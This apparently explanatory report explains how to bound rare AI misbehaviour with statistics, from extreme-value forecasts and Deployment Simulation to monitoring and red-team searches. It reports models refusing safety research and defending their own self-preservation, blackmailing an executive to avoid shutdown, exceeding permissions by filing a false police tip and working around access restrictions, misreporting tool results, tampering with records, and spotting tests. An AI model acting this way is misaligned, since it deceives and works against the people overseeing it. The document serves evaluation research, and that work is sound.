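The logarithms are natural. A higher probability always gives a higher score. For example, a probability of one in a million gives −2.63 and a probability of 1% gives −1.53.

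Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, says that under fairly general conditions these values follow one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the Gumbel family. The logarithm of the share of inputs that exceed a given score then falls in a straight line as the score rises:

log(share above the score) = *a* × score + *b*

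The method fits *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. For the worst of *n* inputs, it finds the score at which the share is 1/*n*, which is −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*, and converts that score back to a probability.

Along the fitted line, the size of the worst probability's exponent shrinks by the same factor each time the number of inputs grows tenfold. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 messages, the line puts the top 1% of messages above 10^−6 and the top 0.1% above 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds, so the line puts the worst probability at about 10^−2.67 for 10,000 messages and 10^−1.78 for 100,000.

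| Number of messages | Score | Elicitation probability of the worst message |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.81 | 0.22% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.41 | 1.7% |

Even if the tester has seen no false promises, they can forecast that a customer will eventually send a message with nearly a 2% chance of producing one. The forecast is sensitive to the slope of the line. With the same starting value of 10^−6, the forecast would be 5% if the exponent shrank to 0.6 of its value at each step, and 0.3% if it shrank to 0.75. Because only ten scores determine the line, chance differences between test sets can easily cause errors of this size.

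Jones and colleagues also forecast the share of inputs whose probability of producing the behavior exceeds a chosen threshold, and the chance that the behavior occurs at least once when the model replies once to each of *n* inputs. That chance can be high even if no single input is very likely to produce the behavior.

They tested the method mainly on requests for information about 19 dangerous substances, using up to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. They came within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, so the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 came within a factor of ten 86% of the time.

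The method gave underestimates, which make the model look safer than it is, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. A developer who uses one of its forecasts to support a claim that a behavior is absent should still add a margin for error. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates as future work.

Most of these tests used the probability of one specific sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. A smaller experiment sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 requests and counted any reply that contained a key term. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, probably in part because the worst probabilities were much higher, which left less room for error on a logarithmic scale. Another experiment used 100,000 sets of instructions for an AI assistant and measured how likely each was to make the model choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer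 to a multiple-choice question. Errors were also small, though multiple-choice answers may not reflect how a model acts in open-ended work.

All the forecasts assume that test and deployment inputs come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues suggest using past conversations or a small beta test, but people may change their requests once they learn how a model responds. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the extreme example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032, a change that no forecast from today's inputs would predict. Hilton considers methods that examine a model's internals more promising for such failures, but the experiments behind this view used very small models.

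The forecasts also extended at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend smoothly to billions of inputs, but going from 1,000 test messages to the 2.5 billion that ChatGPT receives in a day means extrapolating over more than six orders of magnitude, and the trend could change anywhere in that range. If one message in a million combines a canceled flight with an expired voucher in a way that completely confuses the model, the ten riskiest messages in an ordinary test won't reveal it.

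### Lower bounds that are certain

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, calculate a lower bound on the elicitation probability. They treat the possible replies to an input as a tree in which each branch is a choice of token with a known probability. Their algorithm explores part of the tree, and whenever it reaches text that the grader flags, it adds that text's probability to a running total. If it finds three different false promises with probabilities of 2, 1 and 0.5 in a million, the elicitation probability is at least 3.5 in a million, because the unexplored part of the tree can only add to the total.

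Unlike a confidence bound, this bound can't be wrong because of unlucky sampling. It is also valid regardless of which branches the search explores. Nazeri and colleagues favor branches where the model's internal activity resembles its activity during harmful replies. If that resemblance is misleading, the search finds less and the bound is lower, but still valid.

In one test on a small Llama model at temperature 1, a budget of 1,000 tokens allowed only a few dozen ordinary replies. None was harmful, so the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability of a harmful reply ran from zero to 5.2%. With the same budget, the tree search showed that this probability was at least 4.25 × 10^−7, or about one in 2.4 million. This refutes the claim that the model never gives a harmful reply to that request. It neither contradicts nor supports a claim that the probability is below 0.1%, because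 the true value could be anywhere from one in 2.4 million to several percent.

A lower bound can also be too small to matter. For Phi-4, the corresponding bound was 2.27 × 10^−14. If that were the true probability and all of ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily messages were that one request, a harmful reply would appear about once in 48 years. At temperature 0.2, the search found nothing and the bound was zero. Every probability is at least zero, so this bound is no evidence that the model never gives a harmful reply.

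The guarantee depends on the grader. In most of the reported tests, the grader flagged any reply that contained one of a few listed words, so the bounds strictly apply to the use of those words, not to harm. The method also treats everything that follows a flagged opening as flagged, which would be wrong for a reply that promises a refund and then corrects itself.

In principle, adding up the probabilities of harmless replies could also give a guaranteed upper bound on the probability of a harmful one. If a search confirmed that harmless replies make up 99.9% of the total probability, harmful ones could make up at most 0.1%. This is practical when the answer is a single word, as in a multiple-choice test, but there are far too many possible 100-token replies to check.

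### What an outside tester could use

Most of these methods need more access than a company normally gives to outsiders.

| Method | What it assumes | Access needed | What it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | The grader is accurate | Replies only | An estimate and an upper bound for each input |
| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | The copy fails in all the ways that matter | The model's weights | An estimate for each input |
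| Weighted ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | Unfinished replies show signs of the behavior | Internal activity, and the ability to continue unfinished replies | An estimate for each input |
| Blending (Pernice and Aranguri) | The straight line continues to the original model | Token probabilities from the model and a less safe version | An estimate for each input |
| Extrapolation (Jones and colleagues) | Test and deployment inputs match, and the line continues | Replies, or token probabilities to save cost | A forecast for many inputs |
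| Tree search (Nazeri and colleagues) | The grader raises no false alarms | Token probabilities, and internal activity to guide the search | A certain lower bound for each input |

An outside tester who can only send messages and read replies can sample repeatedly and extrapolate from the results. This takes considerable work, since 100 replies to each of 10,000 messages makes a million replies to grade. Jones and colleagues suggest reducing the work by ending sampling early for messages that are unlikely to be among the riskiest, because only the ten highest scores enter the forecast.

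A tester with access to token probabilities could also add up the probabilities of specific bad replies. The sum is a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of a bad reply, even if the tester can't use the model's internal activity to guide the search. Importance sampling usually requires the model's weights, so the developer of a closed model would have to do the sampling or give the tester special access.

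An outsider can check some of a developer's estimates by running the inputs that the developer considers riskiest. If the developer says that a message has a 1% chance of producing a false promise, 1,000 runs should produce about ten, and a result of zero or 50 would mean that the estimate or the grading is wrong. A claim of one in a billion is much harder to test this way, because 1,000 runs without a false promise would hardly support it, although a single confirmed case would almost certainly refute it.

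## Replayed conversations and records from deployed models

The 0.3% bound from the refund test holds only for the testers' mix of messages, and real customers send a different mix. Suppose 10% of the 1,000 test messages come from angry customers, but 40% of real messages do. If the model makes false promises only to angry customers, its rate in real use will be four times its rate in the test, so the bound rises from 0.3% to 1.2%. In general, a tester can divide each kind of message's share of real use by its share of the test, and multiply the bound by the largest ratio.

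No such factor exists for a kind of message the test left out. If 2% of real messages include a photo of a receipt and no test message does, the model could make a false promise in reply to every message with a receipt. The bound on the overall rate is then about 2.3%.

Testers rarely know which kinds of messages matter or how common each kind is. A developer that already has users can largely avoid this problem by testing the new model on a random sample of those users' conversations.

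### How Deployment Simulation works

In June 2026, OpenAI described a method of this kind, called Deployment Simulation, in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The accompanying paper, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, gives the details. The method has five steps:

- The developer draws user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, after removing information that identifies the users. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the old answer and everything after it.
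- The new model writes the next answer.
- An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
- Graders with fixed instructions check each answer for the listed behaviors. The share of answers that show a behavior is the forecast of its rate after release.
- After release, the developer applies the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compares the results with the forecasts.

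Each replay tests a single reply from the new model, and the earlier replies in the conversation come from the old model. A false promise that the new model would build up to over several replies might therefore not appear. Williams and colleagues simulated more turns in preliminary experiments but found no meaningful improvement in their estimates.

### Forecasts and outcomes

Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million real conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, held between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of behavior: 11 kinds of disallowed or harmful content and nine others, such as lying about tools. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective, but the team registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before any member had looked at the outcomes. It filed one set before the model's release, then improved the simulation and filed a second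 set after release.

The median error across forecasts was a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a behavior with a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be 15 or 6.7. OpenAI says errors in the tail can be roughly ten times larger. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 answers.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
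|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning indicates is untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| "Calculator hacking" (using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search) | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The replays were good at predicting the direction of large changes. When the rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between models, they predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that made earlier models misbehave, was right in seven. But for GPT-5.4, the replays did no better overall than assuming that every rate would be the same as for GPT-5.2.

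Forecasts that are too low matter most for a claim of absence. Twelve of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were too low, including all five that were off by more than a factor of two. Sampling error can't explain the worst one, which was 1.7 per 100,000 when the real rate was 35 per 100,000. With 200,000 replies, that forecast would rest on three or four cases and have an upper bound below 5 per 100,000.

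A developer can use this track record to widen a bound. In the largest underestimate, the real rate was 21 times the forecast. If a newly tracked behavior were like a random addition to the 20 categories, its real rate would have a one-in-21 chance, just under 5%, of exceeding its forecast by an even larger factor. With no cases in 200,000 replays, the usual bound is 0.0015%, and multiplying it by 21 gives about 0.03%, or one in 3,200. Either the bound or the factor could be wrong, so the combined confidence is only about 90%. This rough allowance depends heavily on one bad forecast, and later releases may justify a smaller factor.

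### Simulation fidelity and changed inputs

The forecasts can be wrong because the replay differs from the real product or because users of the new model send different messages. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's real conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and conversations were the same as in real use, so any difference in the rates beyond chance came from the simulation. Comparing these replays with those based on GPT-5.2's conversations showed the effect of the changed inputs.

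The simulation caused most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the simulation generated answers with different software from the real product, and they have since corrected this. Tools are a harder problem, because a web search may return different results in a replay than in the original conversation.

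Replays that involve tools can also be dangerous, because an unreleased agent with access to live systems could do the damage that the test is supposed to predict. OpenAI therefore has another model imitate the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They gave the imitating model the original session, a copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A third model then tried to pick the real session from each pair of real and simulated sessions. It chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the imitating model had none of these aids, that figure was 11.6%.

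Changed inputs caused smaller errors in these releases, but the models were fairly similar and people used them in similar ways. If a company lets its customer-service model issue refunds for the first time, customers will start asking for them in ways that don't appear in last month's conversations. Replaying the most recent conversations helps with gradual drift, but not with a new product feature.

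The main study excluded users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data for model improvement, as well as temporary chats, business accounts, API traffic, and conversations with attached files. People may well choose a temporary chat because the subject is sensitive, so the rate of a behavior there could be quite different. Finding no instances of the behavior in the replays would not put a bound on its rate in any of the excluded uses.

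### Whether models recognize a replay as a test

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use. To see whether replays avoid this problem, Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked it whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replays as evaluations. For conventional evaluations, including tests of coding, mathematics and scheming, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%.

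They also found that the model's written reasoning mentioned being in an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of replays and 27% of the tests for scheming. Replays therefore seem far less recognizable than ordinary tests. But these are averages, and they would hardly change if a model could recognize replays of only a few unusual, high-stakes conversations.

### How rare a behavior replays can find

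OpenAI does not expect its replays to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A behavior at exactly that rate has a 37% chance of never appearing in 200,000 replays. If no cases appear, the rule of three excludes only rates above about one in 67,000, with 95% confidence.

More replays help, but only in proportion to their number. If a behavior occurs once in 10 million conversations, the chance that it appears at least once in a million independent replays is

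1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000

which is 9.5%. Raising the chance to 95% would take about 30 million replays.

Williams and colleagues also registered a prediction that no new kind of misaligned behavior, meaning one that nobody had listed, would occur in ChatGPT conversations at a rate of about 0.003% or more. They tested this by auditing about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4. The calculation behind the threshold assumes that there are at most ten new kinds and that the audit finds any kind that appears at least ten times. At the exact threshold of 0.00286%, a behavior would appear 20 times on average and would have a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The chance that the audit would miss at least one of ten such behaviors is therefore at most 5%.

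The audit found no new kind of misbehavior, which supports the claim if the assumptions hold. The assumption about the audit is the weaker one. The main evidence for it is that a retrospective audit of replays would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but that behavior was fairly common. If the audit reliably noticed only behaviors that appeared at least 100 times, the threshold would be about 0.018%, six times higher.

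### A version that outsiders can run

Outside testers can't see OpenAI's conversations, but anyone can use WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Its creators gave people free access to ChatGPT and, with their consent, published the anonymized conversations. Williams and colleagues had each of three GPT-5 models rewrite the last answer in 100,000 of these chats, then compared the results with real use.

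Predictions from replayed WildChat conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for replays of recent OpenAI conversations. They correctly identified which of two models would have the lower rate of a behavior 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. WildChat replays are therefore useful for rough comparisons between models or companies, but they are weak support for a claim that a behavior is absent.

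Outsiders usually can't read a model's full private reasoning either, and OpenAI's graders use it to recognize misaligned behaviors. Without it, the average error for those behaviors rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1. The increase was not statistically significant (P = 0.115), but there were too few behaviors to conclude that the reasoning is unimportant.

An outsider who finds no cases in 100,000 WildChat replays can report an upper bound of 0.003% on the behavior's rate in conversations like those in WildChat. To extend that bound to current use, they would have to argue that today's conversations are similar enough, which is hard to do for agents that work with files and tools.

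### What a clean record after release shows

After release, a developer can examine real use instead of imitating it, and can examine far more of it than any test contains. But a record without incidents shows only that nobody noticed and recorded one. Counting every unexamined conversation as one in which the behavior did not occur can make the upper bound on the behavior's rate far too low.

Suppose a model has handled *n* conversations. The developer monitors a random share *c* of them, and the monitor catches a share *s* of the cases in the conversations it covers. The monitor then covers only *cn* conversations, so if it records no cases, the 95% bound for a grader that misses cases, 3/(*sn*), becomes

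3 / (*c* × *s* × *n*)

The table applies this to 10 million independent conversations with no recorded false promises.

| Source of the record | Share monitored | Share of cases caught | 95% upper bound on the rate | Expected cases at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect monitoring of everything | 100% | 100% | 0.00003% | 3 |
| A random sample | 5% | 60% | 0.001% | 100 |
| Customer complaints | 100% | 2% | 0.0015% | 150 |

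The last column is 3/(*cs*), which does not depend on the number of conversations. A company that monitors 5% of use and catches 60% of the cases there can't rule out an average of 100 cases in the period covered. More use lowers the bound on the rate, but the bound on the number of cases falls only if the company monitors a larger share of use or catches a larger share of the cases there.

The formula requires a random sample. If the monitor skips business accounts, a clean record is no evidence of how the model behaves with them. If the monitor mostly checks conversations that look risky, the developer should replace *cs* with the share of all false promises that the monitor would catch, which may be higher or lower than under random sampling.

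### Incidents found months later

A case may also have occurred but not yet been found. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which relays reporting by TechCrunch, Anthropic discovered this on September 28, 72 days later, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

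In an automated test, the model was making up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carrying them out. Its instructions ruled out purchases, new accounts and destructive submissions, but not filling in forms. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police had a record of it the whole time, but learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. On September 27, both Anthropic and the police could have truthfully said that they knew of no such incident.

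To allow for delay, a developer can multiply the denominator of the bound by *d*, the share of the cases it will eventually catch that it would have found by the date of the claim. Suppose a model has been in steady use for 13 weeks and each caught case takes ten weeks to find. Only cases from the first three weeks would be known by now, so *d* is 3/13, or 23%. For the company that monitors 5% of use and catches 60% of the cases in that 5%, the number of cases it can't rule out rises from 100 to about 430. If use is growing, *d* is smaller because more of the use is recent.

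Past delays are an imperfect guide to *d*. One of Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents occurred in January 2026, and Anthropic did not find it until August. Known delays also tend to be shorter than delays overall, because the cases that take longest to find have not been found yet.

The false tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026. In others, Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on an outside server, or worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal. The account covers only evaluations and the company's internal use, so it does not bound how often such actions occur when customers use the models.

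Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that the account gives no number of incidents, transcripts reviewed or affected runs, so it doesn't provide a rate for internal use either. The review began in July with cybersecurity tests and later widened to other runs with possible internet access. By October it had found nothing else as severe as the incidents Anthropic had already reported, but the company was still scanning a much larger pool of transcripts. Until that scan is complete, this finding covers only the transcripts already searched, and only incidents the search would have detected.

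Anthropic has since built a tool to block such actions, and Bot Mutiny reports that the tool stopped every case in the account when the company tested it on them. That check is necessary, but it probably overstates *s*, because the company already knew about those cases. In an earlier check, Anthropic found that the classifiers in one of its products would have blocked two of its three main cybersecurity incidents. Even if those three were a random sample of such incidents, the 95% lower bound on *s* would be only about 14%, and the upper bound on the rate would be about seven times what it would be with a perfect monitor.

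## Deliberate searches that find nothing

Ordinary conversations may never contain the situation that would provoke a behavior, so developers also search for it deliberately. In red-teaming, people try to make a model misbehave. In an automated audit, another model does this, often by playing the user and simulating the tested model's environment. Both methods use inputs that seem likely to produce the behavior, but an upper bound on its rate requires inputs drawn at random from the target population.

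A deliberate search doesn't measure how often a behavior occurs in ordinary use, whether or not it finds the behavior. If a red team writes 1,000 messages designed to extract a false refund promise and gets none, the upper bound of 0.3% on the rate of false promises applies at best to messages that this team would write. A model that makes false promises in response to 10% of a red team's messages may hardly ever make them to real customers, who seldom write that way.

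### When a failed search is strong evidence

A failed search can still be better evidence than random sampling about whether a disposition exists at all. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that the model has a fault that makes it promise refunds in response to one unusual kind of complaint, which appears in one message in 10,000. A thousand random messages would miss the fault about 90% of the time, so a clean result lowers the 20% only to 18.4%. A skilled red team might have a 90% chance of finding the same fault. If it finds nothing, Bayes' rule gives

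(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) = 2.4%

If the team had only a 20% chance of finding the fault, the result would be 16.7%. The strength of the evidence depends on this chance, which someone has to justify.

The best justification is that the red team has found faults planted on purpose. If a developer trains ten copies of the model with different faults and the red team finds nine, the 95% lower bound on the team's chance of finding a similar fault is 61%. With that figure, the probability that the real model has the fault falls only to 9%, rather than to 2.4%.

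Minor discoveries also show that a search can work. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* describes 30 automated investigations of this small model with the open instruction to elicit unusual or concerning behavior. None found anything seriously wrong, but one got the model to write a simple program for recording keystrokes, and another found that the model's stories always made nurses female and chief executives male. These findings make it less likely that the auditor was broken, though an auditor that detects stereotypes in stories might still miss careful deception.

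Readers also need to know how much effort went into the search. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes 30 similar investigations of a larger model, in which the auditor took a median of 85 actions. Most produced no finding. These null results are much more informative than null results from 30 single questions, because the auditor could follow up on anything odd.

Running more prompts adds little evidence if the prompts are too similar. For the same system card, Anthropic ran about 52,000 prompts that gave Sonnet 4.5 an opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage a competing AI's research or frame a user for a crime. In the 26,000 that let the model reason at length before answering, it never acted deceptively. The rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.012% on the rate of deception. But the prompts were variations on three families of scenarios. If the model's behavior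 depended only on the family, there would be only three independent trials and the bound would be 63%, and even that assumes the families were drawn at random.

Seemingly small changes to a test scenario can affect what a search finds. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic report that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often in a fictional cancer-research scenario when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, so a search that always used the name Claude would have understated the problem.

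### Estimating what the search has not found

A search that keeps finding new kinds of failure has probably not found them all. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, turns this intuition into a number. If *n* random trials reveal *s* kinds of failure that appear exactly once, the probability that the next trial reveals a new kind is about

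*s* / *n*

For example, suppose 1,000 random customer conversations contain 40 failures of 12 kinds, and five of those kinds appear only once. The chance that the next conversation contains a new kind of failure is then about 0.5%.

On average, *s*/*n* is slightly above the true probability that the next trial shows a new kind of failure, where *s* is the number of kinds seen exactly once in *n* trials. For a kind with a rate of *p*, the chance that it is unseen after *n* trials and then appears in the next one is *p*(1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that it appears exactly once in *n* trials is *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1), and dividing by *n* gives *p*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1), which is only slightly larger than the first expression when *p* is small. Adding up each expression over all kinds gives the probability of a new kind and the average value of *s*/*n*, respectively.

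*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) proposes using *s*/*n* to decide when to release software. In simulations of a program with 20 bugs, each affecting 5% of users, the estimate averaged 29.3% after 25 user reports, and the true probability of a new bug averaged 27.7%. But "upper bound" is too strong a name, because the estimate was at or above the true probability in only 53% of the simulated samples, far short of 95% confidence.

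The estimate is also useless when a test finds no failures. After 1,000 trials without a failure, *s* is zero and so is the estimate, but the upper bound on the total failure rate is still 0.3% by the rule of three.

A developer who checks the estimate every day and stops at the first low value tends to stop too early. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays et al., 2026) provides an upper bound that remains valid however often the developer checks. The method can be explained with a bettor who starts with $1 and bets that the chance of a new kind of failure is below 10%. Each trial without a new kind raises the bettor's money by 10%, and each new kind cuts it by 90%. If the true chance is 10% or more, the odds don't favor the bettor, who has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The developer can therefore stop as soon as the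 bettor has $20 and conclude with 95% confidence that the chance is below 10%.

This takes 32 trials in a row without a new kind of failure, compared with 29 for a test of fixed length. But early trials often reveal many new kinds, which would ruin the bettor, so Li and colleagues combine many bettors who start at different times and bet different amounts. They tried the method on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 kinds. Because there were so many kinds, it took 3,045 sessions on average to show even that the chance of a new one was below 10%.

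These methods become unreliable when searchers adapt to what they find. Two red teams could each make 200 attempts and discover the same ten kinds of failure, but get different estimates. If one team moves on after each discovery, all ten kinds appear exactly once and its estimate is 10/200, or 5%. If the other team repeats each successful attempt to confirm it, no kind appears exactly once and its estimate is zero. The teams know the same things about the model, and neither estimate describes what customers will encounter.

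Li and colleagues' method can correct for a search that favors some inputs, but only if the tester knows how much more often each input appears in the search than in real use, and the inputs cover everything users might send. A developer who deliberately draws twice as many messages from angry customers knows this ratio, but a red team that invents a new message doesn't know how often users would send it.

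A falling rate of discovery is still somewhat reassuring, but the searchers may just have run out of ideas. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) warns that a slowing discovery curve does not mean that nothing is left to find, and cites an analysis which estimated that Shakespeare knew at least 35,000 words that do not appear in his known works. If an audit stops finding new failures, a second team with different methods is a good check. If that team quickly finds new kinds of failure, the first team stopped finding them because it had run out of ideas.

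### A search for sabotage by research assistants

The UK government's AI Security Institute looked for sabotage by GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes scenarios in which each model worked as a research assistant inside an AI company. Each model had to change, improve or monitor the behavior of an AI model, sometimes itself, and had opportunities to do the work badly on purpose. Another model played the users and the computer system, and could rewind a conversation to try a different approach.

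A model grader flagged a small share of the runs as sabotage. People reviewed a subset of these and judged them all false positives, mostly because the models had given reasonable justifications for actions that were not the best available. Souly and colleagues could not completely rule out that some were attempts at sabotage, but thought it more likely that the models had misunderstood the scenario. They report no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models.

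The result supports the claim that these models committed no sabotage in these scenarios that the grader and reviewers recognized. How strongly it supports a broader claim depends partly on the grader's sensitivity, which is hard to judge because there were no confirmed cases to tune it on. Souly and colleagues relied on human review for this reason, but reviewing flagged runs cannot find sabotage that the grader missed.

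Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 also frequently refused to help, especially with research meant to reduce a model's autonomy. They sometimes objected that self-preservation was worth keeping in certain circumstances, or that an AI should not take part in its own training. A run that ends in an open refusal is not a case of sabotage, but it gives little evidence about how the model would have done the work. If 400 of 1,000 runs ended in refusals, only the other 600 would count, and the upper bound on the sabotage rate among completed tasks would rise from 0.3% to 0.5%.

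The refusal rates show how a search can distort what it measures. Souly and colleagues told the model running the scenarios to look for misalignment, and it sometimes reframed a harmless task to provoke an objection. For instance, it turned an exercise in improving mathematical ability into one about doing students' homework. The study's refusal rates therefore do not predict how often researchers would meet refusals in daily work, although the team did encounter two refusals in its own work. In one, Sonnet 4.5 declined to help format text for the study.

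Souly and colleagues describe their findings as initial evidence against a disposition to sabotage safety research. They note that a model might sabotage work only when it is highly confident that nobody will catch it, or only after a trigger that the tests did not include. They also note that the tests covered a limited set of scenarios and no other kinds of harm, such as corrupting data or steering a company's decisions.

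The models may also have recognized the tests. None could reliably distinguish transcripts of ordinary programming tasks in the simulated environment from real use, and the best was right 62% of the time. They found the sabotage scenarios much easier to identify, often because the stakes were unusually high. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases without extended reasoning and 36.3% with it. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but this is weak evidence that it did not suspect a test, because Souly and colleagues could not read its reasoning.

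### The blackmail evaluation

The history of one well-known test shows that a score of zero can mean different things for different models. In 2025, Anthropic published experiments in which a model worked as an assistant at a fictional company, learned that an executive planned to shut it down, and came across evidence that the executive was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in up to 96% of runs. This result refuted any claim that the model would never blackmail someone, but it did not measure how often the model would do so in ordinary use. Later that year, Anthropic said it had never seen a Claude model do anything comparable in the real world.

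Later models scored zero or close to it. On the enlarged set of about 52,000 prompts, Sonnet 4.5 took two deceptive actions. Anthropic treated this as a great improvement, but noted that the model was much more likely than its predecessors to consider that it was being tested, which made its behavior in realistic settings harder to predict.

Anthropic was more skeptical about Haiku 4.5, which behaved almost perfectly in the same kinds of scenarios, with a handful of bad edge cases. The model remarked so often that it was in a test that Anthropic declined to report full results, writing that this awareness had "largely invalidated" the scenarios. The company added that poor results would still have been concerning. This makes sense because a model that commits blackmail when it suspects a test will do so in at least some circumstances, while good behavior under the same suspicion is much weaker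 evidence of how the model would act if it didn't suspect a test.

In May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues reported another problem with these scores. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, but no other released models, on artificial scenarios that resembled the evaluation. They measured the effect of such training on the older Sonnet 4. Examples in which the model did not take the unethical option reduced its average rate of misbehavior across the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests from 22% to 15%. Examples that also explained the model's ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of them reduced it to about 1%.

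Training on scenarios similar to the blackmail test lowered the model's score on it but did not reduce misalignment on held-out audits, which used situations unlike those in the training. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised users on their own ethical dilemmas, gave the same improvement on the test and better results on the audits. Two models can therefore have the same score on the blackmail test but act differently elsewhere.

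Sonnet 4.5's near-zero score thus supports a claim about scenarios like those in its training. In situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models. Opus 4.5 scored 0% without training on the test scenarios, which is better evidence that its improvement extends beyond them. Kutasov and colleagues still say that the score does not guarantee safety in all situations. They ran their own experiments on models whose initial training predated publication of the blackmail scenario, so that training included no text about it, but the training data of later models may well have.

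### A new search in summer 2026

Lynch and colleagues then looked for failures that the old test would not reveal. They wrote simulated deployments in which an agent could plausibly do harm and had an automated auditor run them on leading models. They read the transcripts, adjusted the scenarios and tried again. Once they had a convincing example of a failure, they stopped changing the scenario and ran it 20 times on each of about a dozen models to see how often the failure recurred.

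Besides the covert sabotage already described, they found three new kinds of failure. Some models altered company records to help a founder hide a payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 did this in all 20 runs, while Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. Some models gave false labels when grading other models' transcripts. In a simulation set inside Anthropic, Opus 4.5 steered a hesitant employee toward disclosing confidential safety results after managers had told the model to drop the matter.

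The last case undermines the broad claim that a model scoring 0% on the earlier test will not take harmful action on its own initiative. It is consistent with Opus 4.5's 0% score, because the model did not blackmail anyone. When Lynch and colleagues ran a later version of the scenario 20 times, Opus 4.5 never disclosed the information to outsiders itself. A reader who saw only that result would not know that the model had done so more often in earlier versions, where the human go-between was more active.

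The same caution applies to zeros for other models. Lynch and colleagues developed the record-tampering scenario mostly against Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, so they may not have found the version most likely to provoke the behavior in Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 4.6 showed the behavior in none of its 20 runs, which gives an upper bound of 13.9% on its rate in that exact scenario but no bound for variations that nobody tried.

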